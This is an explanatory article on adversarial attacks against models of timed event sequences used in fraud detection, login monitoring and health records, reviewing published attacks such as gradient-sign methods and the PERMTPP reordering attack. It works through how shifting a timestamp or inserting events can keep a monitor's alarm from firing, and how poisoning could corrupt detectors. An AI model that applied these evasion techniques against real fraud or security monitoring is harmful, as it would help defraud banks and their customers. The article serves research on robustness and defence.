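# Adversarial attacks on event-time data in security, finance and health monitoring

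## Event sequences, the models that read them, and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack on event-time data deliberately changes a record of timed events, or the events themselves, causing a model to make a wrong forecast, make a wrong classification or miss an alarm. The record is an event sequence, a list of events in time order, each with a timestamp and a mark. The mark is the event's type, such as a merchant category, a login result or a diagnosis code. Three invented examples follow.

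| Source | Event sequence |
|---|---|
| Card payments | 08:10 bakery; 12:45 fuel; 23:52 electronics |
| Logins | 02:14:03 failure; 02:14:05 failure; 02:14:09 success |
| Patient record | 3 March, diagnosis of type 2 diabetes; 17 March, first prescription of metformin; 9 June, emergency admission |

Real records hold more than this. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes data from the financial company Revolut in which each event has a timestamp and a set of named fields, such as the kind of event and the direction of a payment. Timestamps also vary in precision. *Flexible Intensities Matter* (Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle, 2026) uses two medical collections. The disease histories in the UK Biobank, a study of more than 500,000 people, give first diagnoses in days since birth, while the intensive-care database MIMIC-IV gives drugs and procedures to the minute. Moving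 an entry by twenty minutes will usually not change the UK Biobank record, but it can change the order of events in MIMIC-IV.

### The conditional intensity and the log-likelihood

A marked temporal point process is a probability model of when the next event comes and which mark it has, given the events so far. Its central quantity is the conditional intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment, given the history. Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, defines it as a ratio:

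λ(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here f(t) is the probability density of the next event's time, and F(t) is the probability that the next event has occurred by time t, both given the history. The denominator is therefore the probability that the next event has not yet occurred, so the intensity accounts for the time since the last event. If the intensity is 0.5 per hour, the chance of an event in the next minute is about 0.5/60, or 0.8 percent.

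With several marks, each mark k has its own intensity λ(t, k), and these add up to the total λ(t). If an event occurs at time t, it has mark k with probability λ(t, k)/λ(t), that mark's share of the total (*Structured Neural Marked Point Processes for Interpretable Event Interaction Modeling*, 2026).

The log-likelihood measures how well such a model fits a sequence. For events at times tᵢ with marks kᵢ, observed from time 0 to time T, it is

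log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ, kᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

For each event, the sum adds the logarithm of the intensity that the model assigned to that event's mark at that time, computed only from earlier events. This sum is higher when the model assigned high intensity to the events that occurred. The formula then subtracts the integral of the total intensity over the whole window, including the gaps between events and the time after the last one. Without that subtraction, a model could improve its score by assigning high intensity to every mark at all times.

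Because λ(t, k) is the total intensity times the probability of the mark, the first sum splits in two:

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) + Σ log P(kᵢ | tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

The middle sum measures how well the model predicts which event occurs, and the other two terms measure how well it predicts when. Mehrtens and colleagues used this split to compare old and new models, and found that a more flexible intensity improved the timing score but left the mark score almost unchanged. On the five standard test datasets, the models also differed far more in their timing scores than in their mark scores. Two models that predict the next mark equally well may therefore respond quite differently to a shifted timestamp.

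An analyst fits a model by choosing the parameters that maximize log L on past sequences. An attacker can use the same formula to search for a changed history under which the model assigns the true next events as low a likelihood as possible, as Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025) do in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*.

### A Hawkes process with one moved event

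In a Hawkes process each event raises the intensity for a while afterwards. Take one with the intensity

λ(t) = 0.2 + Σ 0.8 · exp(−(t − tᵢ))

where time runs in hours and the sum covers all events before t. The base rate is 0.2 events per hour. Each event adds 0.8 at once, and this addition shrinks to about 37 percent of its size with every hour that passes. The area under one such bump is also 0.8. That area is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly sets off. At 1 or above the process can grow without limit; at 0.8 the bursts die out.

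Suppose events occur at 1.0 and 2.0 hours, and a monitoring program computes the intensity at 2.5 hours. The first event is then 1.5 hours old and contributes 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.18. The second is 0.5 hours old and contributes 0.8 × 0.607 = 0.49. Adding the base rate brings the intensity to about 0.86, which triggers an alarm set at 0.8.

If the log instead records the second event at 1.2 hours, the number and order of events stay the same, but that event's contribution falls to 0.8 × 0.273 = 0.22. The intensity at 2.5 hours is then about 0.60, so the alarm does not go off.

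The example depends on when the program is scheduled to compute the intensity. The intensity is 1.0 right after the first event, so a monitor that computed it continuously would have raised the alarm in both cases. The false timestamp makes the intensity fall below 0.8 sooner, at about 2.09 hours instead of about 2.60.

By log-likelihood, the altered sequence fits the model slightly better than the true one, so it does not look odd by this measure. Over the window from 0 to 2.5 hours, the log-likelihood is −3.47 for the altered sequence and −3.75 for the true one. This is because events in a Hawkes process tend to cluster, and the alteration made a tighter cluster.

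Many current models replace the sum of bumps with a neural network. An encoder condenses the history into a list of numbers, and a second component turns these into an intensity. Such a network can represent interactions among several events, but we can no longer read off the contribution of a single event, as we could in the calculation above. It is less clear how much accuracy the networks gain. When Mehrtens and colleagues gave Hawkes processes flexible base rates and bumps, most of the advantage that earlier comparisons had reported for neural models disappeared.

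### Forecasting, classifying and scoring

Organisations put these sequences to different uses, and a wrong timestamp does different damage in each.

The first is to forecast the next event. In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained a model on customer histories from a public dataset of 100,224 bank clients. The model receives each event as a short sequence of codes, including one for the time since the previous event, and predicts the codes of the next event. An artificial event at the end of each history marks the present day, so the forecast also accounts for how long the customer has been inactive.

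Burakov's formula encodes time gaps coarsely, giving every gap from about 54 to 61 minutes the same code. An attacker can move a payment by a few minutes without changing the model's input, as long as the gaps before and after it keep their codes.

Other systems classify a whole sequence, for example as fraud or no fraud. Revolut's PRAGMA condenses a customer's full history into one list of numbers, from which a small second model estimates credit risk or detects fraud. PRAGMA represents the time of each event both as the logarithm of the seconds between that event and the latest one, and as the hour, weekday and day of the month. Moving a payment from 3 a.m. to 3 p.m. changes both representations. Ostroukhov and colleagues report only relative improvements for PRAGMA, saying that absolute figures are commercially sensitive, so their paper gives no error rate against which to measure an attack's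 effect.

Forecasting models can also do this second job, though not always better than older methods. When predicting which products a customer would take up, a classifier using EventGPT's summaries of customer histories scored slightly below one using 114 hand-built features, such as counts, sums and times since the last purchase. An attacker targeting a bank may well face a model that uses features like these.

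In the third use, the model scores how abnormal a sequence is without training on examples of attacks. Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes*, fit a point process to normal sequences and use it to stretch and compress the time axis so that the events in a normal sequence arrive at a constant average rate of one. They square the gaps between the rescaled events, add up the squares, divide by the total length and compare the result with the results for the training sequences. An unusually high or low value counts as abnormal, so the method can also flag a sequence for being too regular.

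The log-likelihood itself, the obvious alternative score, failed completely in one of the simulations, where a computer went down and its traffic moved to another machine. This is consistent with the Hawkes example. The test with squared gaps did well in all four simulations. But the abnormal sequences came from simulated changes, faults injected into server logs and earthquakes in other regions, not from a person who knew the test and tried to pass it.

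Three measures of quality recur in this field:

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the predicted and the actual value, for instance in hours until the next event, whichever way the prediction erred.
- Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right.
- ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (a fraud, say) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

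Accuracy is misleading when positive cases are rare. In Burakov's test data, customers took up one of the four products in 132 of 243,936 customer-months, so a program that always answered "no" would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time but useless. ROC AUC avoids this problem, and EventGPT scored between 0.79 and 0.92 on it when forecasting five kinds of first-time transaction. But ROC AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so a manipulation that lowered every score by the same amount would leave it unchanged and could still prevent every alarm that relies on a fixed threshold.

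### Ways to manipulate a sequence

An attacker can change the events themselves, the record of them in the log, or what the model learned from earlier logs. These attacks require very different access.

| Manipulation | What changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Act at a different time | The real time of an event; the log stays accurate | Only the ability to act: a card, an account, a login |
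| Add real but misleading events | The number of accurate entries | The same, and the means to pay for each event |
| Alter the stored record | Times, marks or entries, after the fact | Permission to write to the log or database, legitimate or stolen |
| Shift the clock | All new timestamps from one source, together | Control of the machine's clock or of the time service it follows |
| Change the training data | What the next version of the model learns | Permission to write to the training set, or a way to get one's own events into it |

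The third row is record tampering, which means altering, adding or deleting log entries. In the first two rows, nobody tampers with the log. A customer who waits an hour before the next transfer, or buys a few cheap items in between, leaves an accurate but misleading record. Measures that protect log integrity do nothing against this. Events can be missing from the log with or without tampering, since a person can pay in cash or delete the entry for a card payment.

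Some cases are borderline. Khorshidi, Wang and Mohler point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Temporal Point Process* that anyone can mislead a program that forecasts crime from police reports by reporting a crime that never happened. The attacker needs only a telephone, not a password, and leaves the database intact. The police did receive the report, but the crime and its time are false.

A shifted clock moves all events from one source by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. A model that uses only those gaps computes the same result. The shift can affect the result when the analyst merges several sources into one sequence, or when the model also uses the hour of the day.

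Training data is often less well protected than it may seem. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes industrial plants whose operators retrain attack detectors on data from daily operation because the normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of faulty sensors while the operators collect this data, so that the retrained detector treats a real attack as normal.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

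Machine learning researchers classify these manipulations by when they take effect. Evasion changes the input to a trained model so that its output is wrong, as the false timestamp does in the Hawkes example. Poisoning changes the training data so that the model learns something wrong. An attacker could do this by adding clusters of harmless events to the data the analyst uses to estimate the 0.2 and the 0.8.

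A poisoner may want to degrade the model overall, cause errors on a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, which is a pattern that triggers a wrong output whenever it appears in later input. A simple method is to change the training labels, the answers attached to training examples, such as "fraud" or "default". These labels are different from marks. Often the attacker can change only the events, because fraud investigators or courts decide the labels later.

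Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker has access to the model's parameters, and in a black-box attack the attacker does not. NIST classifies the many situations in between as grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. White-box attacks matter mainly as a test of the worst case, because a bank, for example, does not release its fraud model.

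Attackers do not need access to a model's internals to attack it. If the model answers queries, an attacker can try out variants and watch the results. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot send queries can train a substitute model on similar data, develop the attack on it, and then use that attack on the real model. This often succeeds because different models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Chakraborty and colleagues include this idea in their formulation, where the attacker's model represents only what the attacker believes about the real one.

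NIST reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had designed to fool it. These used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. The study covers only one product and one kind of fraud, but it is a reason to treat success rates from laboratory attacks as measurements of the models, and to look elsewhere for evidence of which attacks criminals use in practice and how often.

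### Budgets, gradient-sign attacks and adversarial training

Any model will fail if the attacker may replace the entire input. Experiments therefore set a perturbation budget, a limit on how much of a sequence the attacker may change. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of models for regularly spaced measurements, limits both the size of the change to any data point and the share of points the attacker may touch. For event sequences, the budget could limit how many minutes each event shifts, how many events are added or how much money is spent. Measuring the total change with a single number is hard because a tiny shift can swap the order of two events, while shifting all events by the same large amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Chakraborty and colleagues address this with a distance between sequences designed for the purpose.

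Within a budget, the standard white-box method follows the gradient. A loss is a number that says how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient says, for every input value, how fast the loss would grow if that value rose a little. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), keeps only the direction of each slope and moves every value by the full permitted amount ε:

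x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The method comes from work on images, where one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

In the Hawkes example, the attack takes one line of arithmetic. The attacker wants a low intensity at 2.5 hours, so the loss is the intensity with its sign reversed. Moving the first event later raises the intensity by 0.18 per hour, and moving the second later raises it by 0.49 per hour. Both slopes are positive, so the attacker should move both events earlier. A budget of seven minutes per event is enough to lower the intensity from 0.86 to 0.79, just below the alarm threshold. An attacker who did not know the values 0.2 and 0.8 could fit a Hawkes process to similar logs and would get the same two signs, so a substitute model works as well as the original here.

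In a neural network the slopes change as the input moves, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

xₛ₊₁ = Π(xₛ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₛ)))

where s counts the steps. The symbol Π stands for the projection: if a step has left the permitted region around the original input, the method moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. When they restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around the same image, it kept arriving at nearly the same loss. They conjecture from this that no other method which relies on gradients alone will do much better.

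Khorshidi and colleagues adapt both methods to event times. Their printed formula for the repeated version centres the permitted region on the most recently shifted point rather than the original point. Taken literally, this would let the total shift grow with every step, so it is worth checking the budget in such an experiment before comparing its results with others.

Event data also limits which calculated changes are possible. Events must stay in chronological order, a payment cannot take place before its account exists, and a mark is a category, so it cannot change by a small amount. NIST notes that researchers who applied image attacks unchanged to network traffic and similar data produced inputs that could not occur. An attacker who acts through behaviour can choose only future events, because they cannot alter those already in the log.

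The best-known defence uses the attack itself. In adversarial training the developer generates attacked examples during training and attaches the correct answers to them. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a problem in two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the permitted change δ that does the most harm to the model's prediction for an example x with the correct answer y. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to keep even this harm small. Of the networks trained this way, the one for handwritten digits kept more than 89 percent accuracy against the strongest attacks tested, and the one for small colour photographs kept 46 percent.

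The defence takes extra computing time, because each training step contains an attack, and it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary input. It protects only against the kind of change that the developer put into the inner problem, so a model trained to withstand timestamps shifted by ten minutes may still fail when someone adds a purchase. Claims for defences in general also call for caution, because one team cited by NIST broke 13 published defences with attacks designed specifically against them.

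## The first attacks on neural models of event times

Research on attacks against neural point processes began in 2022, when Khorshidi and colleagues adapted attacks on image models to event times and added some of their own. They said that, to the best of their knowledge, their work was the first of its kind. *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-Based Data*, from the same year, also presents a method that shifts events and adds new ones, but its events are camera data used in place of an ordinary image. In 2025 Chakraborty and colleagues called their own method the first attack on marked temporal point processes. The two claims are compatible because Khorshidi and colleagues studied models that handle only times, not marks.

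### The two models

Both models encode the gaps between events with a recurrent neural network, which updates its list of numbers, h, after processing each gap. The models differ in how they turn h into an intensity.

The exponential hazard model computes the intensity at a time τ after the last event as

λ = exp(w·τ + v·h + b)

The term v·h + b sets the intensity right after the event, and w sets how fast it then rises or falls. Training sets a single w for all histories, so between two events the intensity can only rise or only fall, and if it falls, it approaches zero. The intensity of a Hawkes process levels off at the base rate instead, so this model cannot reproduce a Hawkes process exactly.

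The fully neural model, from *Fully Neural Network based Model for General Temporal Point Processes* (2019), avoids this restriction, so the intensity curve can take a much wider range of shapes. Its network outputs the area under the curve since the last event, and the derivative of that area with respect to τ is the intensity. The network also gives the integral in the log-likelihood directly, without numerical approximation.

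### Simulated events and a natural shock

Khorshidi and colleagues simulated three sequences of 100,000 events each. The Hawkes sequence has the same intensity as the worked example in the previous section, with a base rate of 0.2 and a branching ratio of 0.8. The self-correcting sequence has intensity exp(t − N), where N is the number of events so far, so the intensity grows between events and each event cuts it to about 37 percent of its value. The non-stationary Poisson sequence has an intensity that does not depend on past events and varies slowly between 0.01 and 1.99. All three sequences average about one event per unit of time.

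Khorshidi and colleagues also used crimes reported to the Chicago police, to test the models under a natural shock rather than an attack. They trained the models on the years 2016 to 2018, then used them to forecast 2019 and, separately, the pandemic year 2020. The fully neural model fitted the crimes better, but the exponential hazard model's mean negative log-likelihood changed by a smaller percentage, which they count as greater robustness. That percentage is a weak basis for comparison because it depends on the unit of time. Expressing the times in days instead of hours lowers every mean negative log-likelihood by about 3.2, the logarithm of 24, so the percentages change even though the models are the same.

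### Shifting every event

The largest group of attacks applies gradient-sign steps to all events in a sequence, with a budget of 0.1, which is a tenth of the average gap between events. The simplest version takes one step of 0.1, while the iterative version, iFGSM, takes ten steps of 0.01. PGD and another variant add a random start, and miFGSM carries over part of the direction from earlier steps.

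The printed formula for the permitted region could let the total shift grow with every step. This does little harm with these settings for attacks that start from the original data, because ten steps of 0.01 cannot exceed 0.1. But PGD starts from a random shift that can already be as large as 0.1, so its total shift can reach 0.2.

The formulas apply the shift to an input X, which could hold either event times or the gaps between them. If X holds gaps, lengthening ten of them by 0.1 each moves the last event by a whole unit. If X holds times, the attack can swap two neighbouring events less than 0.1 apart by shifting them towards each other, and the formulas don't prevent this. At least 9 percent of the gaps in this Hawkes process are that short.

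The saliency map attack, a variant that takes less computation, shifts only the two events with the highest and lowest gradients. As printed, it shifts the lowest-gradient event in the wrong direction whenever that gradient is negative, which reduces the model's loss. This may help explain why the attack changed the Hawkes parameters of the fully neural model's predictions less than any other attack did.

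### Inserting one event, and the false crime report

The gradient descent attack deletes the first event, inserts a new one at a random time between the first and last events, and moves the new event along the gradient. The printed procedure checks the step size against the budget of 0.1, not the total distance moved, so the new event can travel much further than 0.1. This makes the attack's results hard to compare with those of the attacks that shift every event.

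Time manipulation does not use the gradient. It deletes the first event and inserts one at a random time, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. Khorshidi and colleagues compare this to a false crime report. The comparison fits best when a model takes only a fixed number of recent events, because a new report then pushes out the oldest one. Otherwise, a false report adds an event without deleting one. A real caller could also choose the false time carefully rather than at random, so the experiment may understate the effect of a deliberate series of false reports.

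### Which attacks worked, and how to measure it

When the attacker had access to the model, iFGSM was the most effective attack overall. It was less effective against the exponential hazard model than against the fully neural one, but it still raised the exponential hazard model's negative log-likelihood. Khorshidi and colleagues report that a strong effect requires a budget larger than 0.1, though the changes at 0.1 were already statistically significant.

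They used four measures and called mean absolute error the least expressive of them. An attack can move the prediction closer to the truth by accident. Suppose the next event comes after 1.5 hours, and the model predicts 1.0 hours from the clean input and 1.4 from the attacked one. The attack changed the prediction by 0.4 hours but reduced the absolute error from 0.5 to 0.1 hours. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran PGD against a transformer-based model on data from the shopping site Taobao, the mean absolute error also fell, from 0.973 to 0.708, while the share of correctly predicted marks fell from 43.7 to 18.4 percent.

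Two of the other measures instead overstate the damage. The "fooling error" is the average distance between the model's outputs for attacked and clean input, so it counts even improvements as damage. A symmetric percentage error compares the errors with and without the attack, but only in cases where the attack made the prediction worse. Random shifts that helped as often as they hurt would score above zero on both. The negative log-likelihood does not have this problem, and it also reflects the model's whole predicted distribution.

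For the black-box tests, Khorshidi and colleagues used larger networks of the same type as substitute models. The stronger attacks transferred less well, and single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. The momentum in miFGSM, which is meant to help with transfer, gave no advantage. Single-step attacks worked against the fully neural model with or without access to it, but worked against the exponential hazard model only with access. Because the substitute models shared the target's design, these results do not cover an attacker who has to guess what kind of model a police department or bank uses.

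### Can an attack make a Hawkes process explosive?

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Mechanisms*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, Khorshidi claims that the attacks turn a sub-critical Hawkes process into a super-critical one, raising the branching ratio from below 1 to above 1. An analyst who relied on such a result might conclude that burglaries were triggering more burglaries without limit.

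The 2022 paper supports this with a table of Hawkes parameters for the clean test events, the attacked events and the neural models' predictions. How to read the table depends on the kernel, the function that describes how much one event adds to the intensity as time passes. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) sets out the two common forms. The area under the kernel is the branching ratio in both:

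- α·exp(−βt) has the area α/β.
- αβ·exp(−βt) has the area α.

Khorshidi and colleagues print the second form, without the minus sign, but give the branching ratio as α/β, which is the ratio for the first form. In their simulation β is 1, so both definitions give a branching ratio of 0.8. The fitted values of β are not 1, so the two definitions lead to different conclusions there.

| Events | α | β | α/β |
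|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test events | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.96 |
| Attacked: gradient steps | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| Attacked: one event placed by gradient | 0.99 | 0.908 | 1.09 |
| Attacked: time manipulation | 0.999 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Predicted, no attack | 0.879 | 0.843 | 1.04 |
| Predicted under iFGSM | 0.884 | 0.777 | 1.14 |
| Predicted under time manipulation | 0.730 | 5.35 | 0.14 |

The attacked and predicted rows are for the fully neural model. If α/β were the branching ratio, its fall from 0.96 to 0.77 would mean that the gradient steps made the attacked events more stable. The model's predictions would also be explosive even before the attack.

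The average rate of events shows whether the branching ratio is α or α/β. In a stable Hawkes process, this rate equals the base rate divided by one minus the branching ratio, as *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026) derives. The simulation should therefore produce 0.2/(1 − 0.8), or one event per unit of time. For the clean test events, the table lists a base rate of 0.0129, which gives an average rate of only 0.10 if the branching ratio is α = 0.874. If the column heading is off by a factor of ten and the base rate is 0.129, the average rate is 1.02. The same correction gives a rate between 0.97 and 1.03 for all 18 rows of predictions from the two models. Using α/β instead would give about 3.2 for the clean events. So the branching ratio is α, and the heading is almost certainly a misprint.

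Read this way, the attacked events have branching ratios of 0.99 to 1.00. These ratios reach the threshold but do not clearly cross it, since a printed 1.00 could be rounded from anything between 0.995 and 1.005.

Even these values are doubtful, because the base rate for the gradient attacks is 0.998 as printed, and ten times that with the correction. A base rate of 0.998 would by itself account for nearly all the events, about one per unit of time, so earlier events could have triggered almost none. With a branching ratio of exactly 1, the expected rate would also climb steadily to about 1,300 events per unit of time after 1,000 units. The parameters cannot describe the attacked sequence, because the attacks only shift events or replace one with another, which leaves the number of events unchanged. All three parameters are close to 1. The fitting program might have started from 1 and stopped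 too early, but this is a guess.

The neural model's predictions, by contrast, hardly changed under the attacks that shift events. α rose from 0.879 to at most 0.884. By the formula in *Cox-Hawkes* (2022), the average size of a cluster, which is a spontaneous event and all the events that follow from it, is 1/(1 − α), so it grew from 8.3 to at most 8.6 events. The fit to the clean test events had already missed the simulation's true α of 0.8 by 0.074, about fifteen times the change caused by the attack.

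Time manipulation had a much larger effect, toward stability. It lowered α to 0.730 and the average cluster size to 3.7 events. The average delay between an event and those it directly triggers, 1/β, fell from about 1.2 units to 0.2. For the exponential hazard model, α fell much less, from 0.870 to 0.841. By this measure, time manipulation, which does not use the model, altered the predictions more than any of the attacks that used the model's gradient.

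Khorshidi and colleagues note that both neural models kept their predicted intensities in the normal range. They see the danger in feeding attacked events to a parametric model, such as an ordinary Hawkes process. This would be a poisoning attack, but they designed their sequences for evasion. An attacker trying to push a fitted branching ratio above 1 would do better to optimise the changes for that purpose, and the paper does not include such an attack.

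The thesis also tests two defences, adversarial training and a penalty term for point processes. The penalty reduces the effect of attacks without an extra gradient computation in each training step. The thesis also proposes a detector that learns only from clean sequences, so the developer does not have to anticipate the attack. Such a detector depends on attacked sequences looking unusual, and the attacked sequence in the earlier Hawkes example did not.

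## An attack that reorders events before shifting their times

The attacks that Khorshidi and colleagues tried in 2022 shift event times along a gradient, and any change in the order of events is a side effect. PERMTPP, an attack by Chakraborty and colleagues, starts with the order. One neural network chooses a new order for the events, and a second shifts the timestamps to fit it, without inserting or deleting any events. Reordering changes which mark follows which, and this can matter a lot in a login record, where three failures before a success look more suspicious than three failures after it.

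### How far apart are two sequences?

Because a tiny shift can swap two events while a large common shift leaves every gap unchanged, Chakraborty and colleagues measure the change with a distance between whole sequences:

D = Σ [ |(t′ᵢ − t′₁) − (tᵢ − t₁)| + ρ · 1(k′ᵢ ≠ kᵢ) ]

Here tᵢ and kᵢ are the time and mark of the i-th original event, and t′ᵢ and k′ᵢ are those of the i-th event in the altered sequence after sorting by time. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the two marks differ and 0 otherwise, and the weight ρ is the time difference that counts as much as one mismatched mark. The formula measures time from the first event because datasets rarely record when monitoring began, so shifting every event by five minutes gives a distance of 0.

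For the opposite case, take the marks A, A, B, A at 0, 10, 11 and 20 minutes. Moving the second event by 2 minutes puts it behind B, and the sequence becomes A, B, A, A at 0, 11, 12 and 20. The second and third times each differ from the original by 1 minute, and both places hold a different mark, so the distance is 2 + 2ρ. (As printed, the formula applies the reordering to the marks twice, so that a swap would cancel itself out. The accompanying text makes clear that a swap should count.)

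If B had been at 13 minutes, the same move would have added 2 to the distance and caused no mismatch. The reordering itself adds to the distance only through ρ, and the paper gives no value for ρ. An attacker can keep all four timestamps and swap the marks at 10 and 11, which gives a time distance of zero and a total distance of 2ρ. Swapping the marks of the first and last events in a year of payments also gives a distance of 2ρ, because the formula counts the places that differ and ignores how far a mark moved. If ρ is small, the attacker can rearrange the marks almost freely.

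Counting from the first event also makes the measured change depend on which event moves. If only the first event moves one minute later, the time from it to every other event shrinks by a minute. In a sequence of 51 events, the total change is 50 minutes, whereas moving only the last event by a minute gives a total change of one minute.

The time part of the formula is a Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one set of points into another. Gupta, Bedathur and De (2022), in *Learning Temporal Point Processes for Efficient Retrieval of Continuous Time Event Sequences*, used a related version for sequences of unequal length. For each surplus event, it adds the time left until the end of the recording and one mark mismatch. A distance of this kind could account for inserted and deleted events, which PERMTPP leaves out.

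### The attacker's objective

The attacker looks for an altered history H′ that gives the true events the lowest possible likelihood:

L = Σ [ log λ(tᵢ | H′) − ∫ λ(τ | H′) dτ + log P(kᵢ | H′) ]

This is the log-likelihood of a marked point process, except that the model predicts from the altered history and is scored on the true events. The integral for each event runs from the altered time of the previous event to the true time tᵢ. The attack can lower L by making the model predict a low event rate at tᵢ, a high rate during the wait before it, or a low probability for the true mark.

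Trying every order to find the best one is infeasible, since 51 events have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁶ possible orders. Gradients on the timestamps do not help much either. The model's summary of the history changes smoothly as an event moves towards its neighbour, but jumps when the event passes it. A gradient computed just before that point contains no information about the effect of swapping the two events.

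PERMTPP avoids the jump by choosing the order of events first. In the example, it might choose A, B, A, A. Each event keeps its original time, so the times become 0, 11, 10, 20, which can't occur in a log because they are out of order. The second step adds a shift to each time so that the times increase again, for instance by moving the third from 10 to 12.

### A soft permutation

A reordering of n events can be written as an n × n table of zeros and ones. Each row is a position in the new order, each column is an event in the original order, and a 1 puts that column's event in that row's position. Every row and every column contains exactly one 1. A small change in a network's output either leaves the table unchanged or switches it abruptly to a different one, so training has no useful gradient to follow.

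The remedy is a table of fractions whose rows and columns still add up to 1. A small network first reads the victim model's summaries of the history at each pair of events and gives every pair a score S. The method divides the scores by a number τ, called the temperature, and takes exponentials, which makes them all positive. It then scales each row to add up to 1, then each column, and repeats. Suppose two events start with the rows (1, 4) and (2, 2):

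| Step | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Scale rows | 0.200, 0.800 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Scale columns | 0.286, 0.615 | 0.714, 0.385 |
| Scale rows | 0.317, 0.683 | 0.650, 0.350 |
| Scale columns | 0.328, 0.661 | 0.672, 0.339 |
| After a third round | 0.333, 0.666 | 0.667, 0.334 |

The numbers approach 1/3 and 2/3. The second event has two thirds of the weight in first place, so this is mostly a swap. Halving the temperature squares the starting numbers and changes the result to 0.2 and 0.8. At a tenth of the original temperature, the result is 0.001 and 0.999. Near zero the table is almost a true permutation, but the slopes vanish again, so the temperature has to be low enough to approximate a permutation and high enough to keep the slopes usable.

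The technique is called Gumbel-Sinkhorn. Sinkhorn refers to the repeated scaling, and Gumbel to the random noise that the original method adds to the scores to sample different permutations. The equations for PERMTPP contain no such noise, so taken literally, they always give the same reordering for the same sequence.

Fractions in the table blend events together. With the table above, events at 10 and 11 minutes become events at 10.67 and 10.33, and their marks mix in the same way. A real log cannot contain an event that is one third bakery and two thirds fuel, so a program would have to round the table to a true permutation before the altered sequence could be written into one. Chakraborty and colleagues do not describe this step. If their test sequences still contained blends, part of the measured damage came from inputs that could not occur in a real log.

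### Shifting the times without losing the order

The second network takes the softly reordered events and computes a shift for each. For every event, it uses attention, which assigns a weight to that event and each one before it, then combines them using those weights. A final layer turns the result into a single number, the shift ε.

This network can produce shifted times that break the chosen order, so the loss includes a penalty. For each pair of neighbouring places, the penalty is the amount by which the first time exceeds the second, or zero if the two are in order. For example, the times 0, 11, 10, 20 have a penalty of 1, and 0, 11, 12, 20 have none. Another term keeps the first time in the sequence from falling below zero.

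Training then minimises the sum

L + ρ_D · D + ρ_AB · (order penalty)

over many sequences. The distance is only one term in this sum, so a large enough drop in likelihood can pay for a large change. In PGD, by contrast, the projection returns every step to the permitted region. PERMTPP gives no such guarantee for an individual sequence or event.

The distance in this loss also differs from the one above. It doesn't subtract the first event's time, so shifting all four example events by five minutes gives a distance of 20 instead of 0. For the marks, it uses the forecasting model's probability of the true mark instead of comparing the old mark with the new one. As written, this rewards the attack for leaving the model's forecast correct, the opposite of what L rewards. The code may do something more sensible, but anyone who builds on the method should check.

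After training, the two networks can alter a new sequence in one pass, whereas PGD needs a new search for each one. The abstract claims lower inference times, but the results section includes no timings.

The same loss supports adversarial training:

max over w of min over θ, φ of [ L + ρ_D · D + ρ_AB · (order penalty) ]

Here θ and φ are the parameters of the two attacking networks, and w are those of the forecasting model. The maximum and minimum are swapped relative to the formula of Mądry and colleagues because L is a likelihood, which the defender wants to be high. This method also uses an attacker network that learns across the whole dataset, so the defender does not have to run a separate search for every training example.

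### The four datasets

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets, using 70 percent of the sequences for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.

| Dataset | What an event is | Number of marks | Sequences | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | A user's action on the shopping site | 17 | 2,000 | 51 |
| Twitter | A retweet | 3 | 22,000 | 41 |
| Electricity | A reading of a household device's power use | 5 | 10,000 | 300 |
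| Health | A reading from an electrocardiogram (ECG) | 5 | 10,000 | 500 |

The descriptions of the last three come from earlier papers by members of the same group. *Modeling Continuous Time Sequences with Intermittent Observations using Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2022) sorts Twitter users into three classes by how well connected they are, and uses the class of the user who retweeted as the mark.

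Gupta and colleagues describe the Health dataset as ECG recordings from patients with heart problems. It contains no diagnoses, drugs or admissions, and the mark is the normalised change in the signal. The recordings had up to 10 million entries each, so Gupta and colleagues cut them into pieces of 10,000 and treated each piece as an independent sequence.

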